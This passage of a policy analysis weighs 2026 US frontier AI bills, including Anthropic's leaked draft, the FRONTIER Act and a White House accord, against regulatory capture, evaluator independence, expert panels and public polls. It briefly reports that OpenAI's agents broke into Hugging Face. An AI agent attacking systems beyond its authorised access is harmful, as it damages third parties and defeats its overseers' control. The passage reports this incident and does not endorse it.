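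Anthropic made its biggest concession on preemption of state law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to make it clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down.

After its exclusion from the Pentagon and the June halt, Anthropic had reasons beyond profit to want protection from the executive branch. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, one of the draft's milder critics, conceded that someone who took safety seriously might still limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. He also thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, such as evaluators' access to information. The draft would also let a court stop a developer from using a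 dangerous model internally, which could cost Anthropic a great deal.

Still, every developer, even a careful one, has an interest in being hard to stop. A company's advice is least reliable on that point, which was also the weakest part of Anthropic's draft. Critics found the problem within a weekend because the draft leaked. If Anthropic had quietly put the same clauses into someone else's bill, they might have become law before anyone outside Congress objected.

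### Capture or sincere support

OpenAI's position has also shifted. In September 2026, a year after its warning about SB 53 and two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. This was the first time it had backed a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company may have learned from the break-in, or it may have wanted to head off stricter rules. Meanwhile, its president was a leading donor to the network fighting strict regulation, though with his own money.

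The contents of a proposal are easier to check for regulatory capture than the motives of its supporters. Motives also cannot settle the question, because a self-interested company can support a good law. A rule looks more like capture if it places few duties on its supporters, burdens their smaller rivals, displaces stricter law or lets companies choose their own examiners.

| | AEGIS draft | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
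|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the companies that support it? | Yes | Yes | Only by their promise |
| Does it burden smaller rivals? | Not below its revenue and spending thresholds | Lightly, through reports on models and incidents | No |
| Does it displace stricter state law? | Yes, in part, though Anthropic promises changes | It displaces state law on three subjects but adds duties that California lacks | No |
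| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer, from a register without licensing | The developer, from a list of licensed evaluators | The developer |

The AEGIS draft gives little support to the usual accusation against Anthropic, that it wants to keep competitors out, because the draft would exempt the companies least able to afford compliance. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, made the accusation to the *New York Post*: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." It would be stronger against a rule requiring developers to keep control of a model after release, since companies that publish open-weight models could not comply. The table supports a different worry, that both AEGIS and the accord would let a developer choose a lenient evaluator.

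Opposition from industry is also evidence that a bill is not the industry's own product, but it is weak evidence because companies can oppose a bill in public while winning changes to it in private. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act drew objections from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

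Supporters of compulsion reply that self-regulation is worse than regulatory capture, because it lets developers write the rules alone rather than merely influence them. A developer's safety framework has no public drafting process, and no legislature votes on it. Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as coming from "negative forces", according to CNA, prefers an accord that lets companies choose their own controls and auditors. In *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that she did not expect companies to fix the risks without interventions that change their incentives.

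The reply rebuts the claim that fear of capture is a reason to have no law, but it does not show that a captured law is better than none. A voluntary promise leaves California free to pass a stricter law next year, whereas a weak federal statute with broad preemption would prevent that until Congress acted again. For people worried about capture, the preemption clause therefore deserves as much attention as the safety duties.

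### Who should choose the evaluator

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but evaluators would still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again the next year. Evaluators could win work by charging less and being lenient, as they could under the White House accord. Bullock blames this on the lack of licensing. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

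Licensing would help somewhat. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long campaigned for this model, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting evaluators compete on their methods while the government keeps the power to revoke a license. But the threat of revocation works only if evaluators have enough to lose. Suppose an evaluator has four clients that each pay $5 million a year, and it would lose one of them by writing a strict report. A lenient report would put its license, and so all $20 million, at risk. The evaluator would still do better financially by being lenient unless the chance of losing its license exceeded 25%. An evaluator with a single client would do better by being lenient unless it was certain to lose its license. Most evaluators will have few clients because there are few frontier developers, and the weakness of a bad safeguard may not show for years.

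*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a stronger remedy in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment. Smoke is also easier to measure than the strength of an AI model's safeguards. But this is much better evidence than exists for any arrangement in AI, and it suggests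 that who picks the auditor matters a great deal.

If the government assigns evaluators, an administration with a grudge could send the harshest one to a company it disliked. The same fear made Anthropic want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Drawing lots among licensed evaluators would keep both the government and the developer from choosing, provided every evaluator on the list could test for biological and cyber risks. A developer could object to an evaluator that also worked for a competitor, but not to one with a reputation for being strict. Developers could still pay for the evaluations through fees to a common fund, much as New York will charge its large developers for the office that oversees them.

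## What experts and the public say about compulsory rules

Every company that lobbies over a frontier AI law has something to gain from its wording. Independent experts and the public have less to gain, so lawmakers often cite their views. Those views can't show whether a rule would prevent deaths, because a filter works or fails regardless of what people think of it. But a government is more justified in imposing a rule that most people accept, and a rule with few supporters is unlikely to pass or to survive the next election.

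### The RAND panel

In January and February 2025, RAND asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of measures that might reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*).

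This is the most direct expert evidence against compulsion, but it hardly supports self-regulation, since the experts were not very optimistic about any of the 11 categories.

RAND used a Delphi study, a method it developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously, then see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. RAND ran three rounds. For example, if one expert points out that very few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, others who had not thought of this might lower their rating for compulsory audits in the next round. Because answers are anonymous, nobody would know who had changed their mind, and a famous professor could not sway the group by reputation.

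The method can't distinguish experts who were persuaded from those who gave in to the majority. Groups of experts can also be wrong. Virologists, for example, badly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory trial. RAND's panel was also small, with each expert making up about 4% of it, so inviting a few different experts could have changed the order of categories that were close together.

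### Desirable or feasible

The panel assessed both desirability (roughly, whether a measure would be good) and feasibility (whether anyone could put it into practice), so a low ranking for compulsory audits does not show that they would fail. An expert might believe that compulsory audits would save lives but that Congress would never require them. If that expert also expected companies to adopt some voluntary standards, they could reasonably rank those standards as more promising, even while expecting little benefit from them.

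Feasibility seems to have strongly influenced the experts' views. Romanosky and colleagues report that the experts grew more skeptical about the feasibility of most categories over the rounds, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, so some of the growing doubt may have come from the news rather than from the other experts' arguments.

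The experts answered before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws and well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their forecast about the federal government has held up so far, since Congress has passed nothing. They were less pessimistic about the states, and RAND concluded that progress might depend on state initiatives and voluntary measures, which fairly describes what followed. But Illinois will require yearly audits, and a bipartisan bill in Congress would do the same. Experts who ranked audits low because they thought no legislature would require them now have a reason to reconsider, though those who expected audits to produce only paperwork do not. The chemical industry's record with certification supports the expectation of paperwork.

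Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbors as one way to improve disclosure. A safe harbor protects researchers from being sued by the developer or losing their accounts when they break through a model's safeguards in order to report the flaw. Developers could promise this protection, or a statute could guarantee it without setting safety standards. So an expert who prefers incentives for disclosure to compulsory standards might still want a new law.

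### A larger panel with a different question

Nobody appears to have asked experts about RAND's categories again since the incidents of 2026. The closest later study is another three-round Delphi, from late 2025, with 272 international experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and 187 co-authors (2026) asked which risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who is most responsible for addressing them. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics, and risk managers from financial companies.

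MIT Sloan reports that these experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as regulators and standards bodies. They expected users and the general public to suffer most of the harm while having little power to reduce it, which is the problem of external harm that economists describe. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, argues that competition leaves laboratories and governments with too little incentive to slow down or invest in safety, and that laws and treaties "may become necessary".

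Slattery's conclusion leans the opposite way from RAND's, but the two panels don't contradict each other, because an expert can hold developers responsible for a risk and still want them to address it voluntarily. Slattery's own inference is that this responsibility calls for legal requirements, and it depends on how strong the competitive pressure is.

Experts have also long been more willing to endorse a safety practice than RAND's panel was to endorse a law requiring it. Most experts surveyed on the subject want leading laboratories to let outsiders audit their models, and nearly all think such audits are technically possible. They disagree about who should have the power to require these audits.

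### What the public supports

The American public supports compulsory rules much more strongly than RAND's experts did. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of 1,202 adults surveyed from 24 to 27 September 2026 favored independent safety standards for AI companies, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. People supported requiring companies to meet such standards even if this slowed the technology's development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

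Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Concern about misuse therefore extends beyond specialists. Even so, 73% were also worried about a threat to human survival.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) covers several levels of compulsion. Of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted companies to be required to disclose their safety test results, and 89% wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Support was still 80% for letting the federal government block a risky system. RAND's experts saw a large difference between encouraging disclosure and compelling safety, but most of the public would apparently accept both mandatory disclosure and a government power to block systems.

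Majorities this large are far outside the margin of error, but the wording of a question can still inflate them, because few people want to tell an interviewer that they oppose safety. Quinnipiac also finished its interviews two days before Trump announced the White House accord, whose voluntary auditors might have satisfied some respondents.

They would have had to trust the companies, though, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents did not trust the industry's leaders. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Both polls predate the leak of Anthropic's draft bill. A developer that writes its own rules, whether as a promise or a bill, starts with a legitimacy problem even if the rules are good.

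### Asking people to choose

Poll questions test opinion better when they ask people to give something up. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* also reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. About a third were unsure or did not answer, so there is less agreement about a slowdown than about safety in general.

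The forced choice matters because people will support both goals if they can. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China and 86% supported the safety standards, so at least 55% of respondents must have agreed with both. Politicians on either side of the argument can truthfully claim those people as supporters.

In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five proposals. This suggests that people support regulation even when they have heard the case against it.

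Most of the public already wanted more AI regulation before the summer's attacks. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.

Some of this support probably reflects a dislike of AI rather than a judgment about any particular safeguard. Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers found that only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. In an earlier Gallup survey, 30% of those who wanted to keep rules for safety and data security trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who wanted development to go as fast as possible. People may also want regulation for reasons unrelated to mass casualties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight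 in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. A law on layoffs might satisfy many of them without making a biological attack any harder to carry out.

Slower progress is also easy to accept in a poll, because most people don't know which medicine or product would arrive later, or by how much. They might find it harder to accept a loss of privacy, and the results above concern developer oversight, which doesn't require anyone to read a customer's conversations. A pollster could describe a detector like the one in the invented example, which flagged roughly one innocent user in 20 over a year, and ask whether people would accept it to catch most plotters. Until someone asks, a legislator who cites the 86% to support compulsory user monitoring is going beyond the evidence.

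### From opinion to law

Popular support makes a compulsory rule more feasible than RAND's panel may have assumed, but doesn't guarantee one. More than 80% of Americans have for years supported background checks on all gun buyers, yet Congress hasn't passed them. A popular proposal can lose if its supporters vote on other issues while its opponents pay close attention. Which party controls Congress will probably affect a frontier AI bill's chances more than a few extra points in a poll.

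Polls can be more useful on details that legislators still dispute, such as preemption. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. That comparison omits a middle option, voluntary commitments with outside auditors. Half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passed federal rules, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI.

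The AI Policy Institute adds the first two figures and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But adding the first and third suggests that 66% would accept an end to state rules once federal ones existed. Neither total settles the dispute over the FRONTIER Act, because Representative Trahan's revision would keep stronger state laws in force alongside a federal one.

### A letter from inside the companies

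Employees of AI companies know more than the public about what the models can do, and they often own shares that would lose value if development slowed. More than a thousand of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI established that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

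The letter urges the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the government would help build the means of slowing down in case they became necessary. The letter does not request an immediate slowdown, compulsory audits or a duty to watch for dangerous users, so a signatory could oppose every bill now before Congress without contradicting it.

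SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

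Those signatories' support matters, but the letter includes only people who chose to sign, while a survey of a selected sample would also record disagreement. Nobody knows how many employees read the letter and refused to sign, or never saw it. It is also hard to calculate what share of employees signed. Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't work on frontier models, so the result would depend heavily on who was counted.

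Signing the letter may also have taken little courage, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and their employees were publicly agreeing with them. An anonymous survey would better show what these employees think, especially if it included a question on whether the law should be able to stop their own company's next release.
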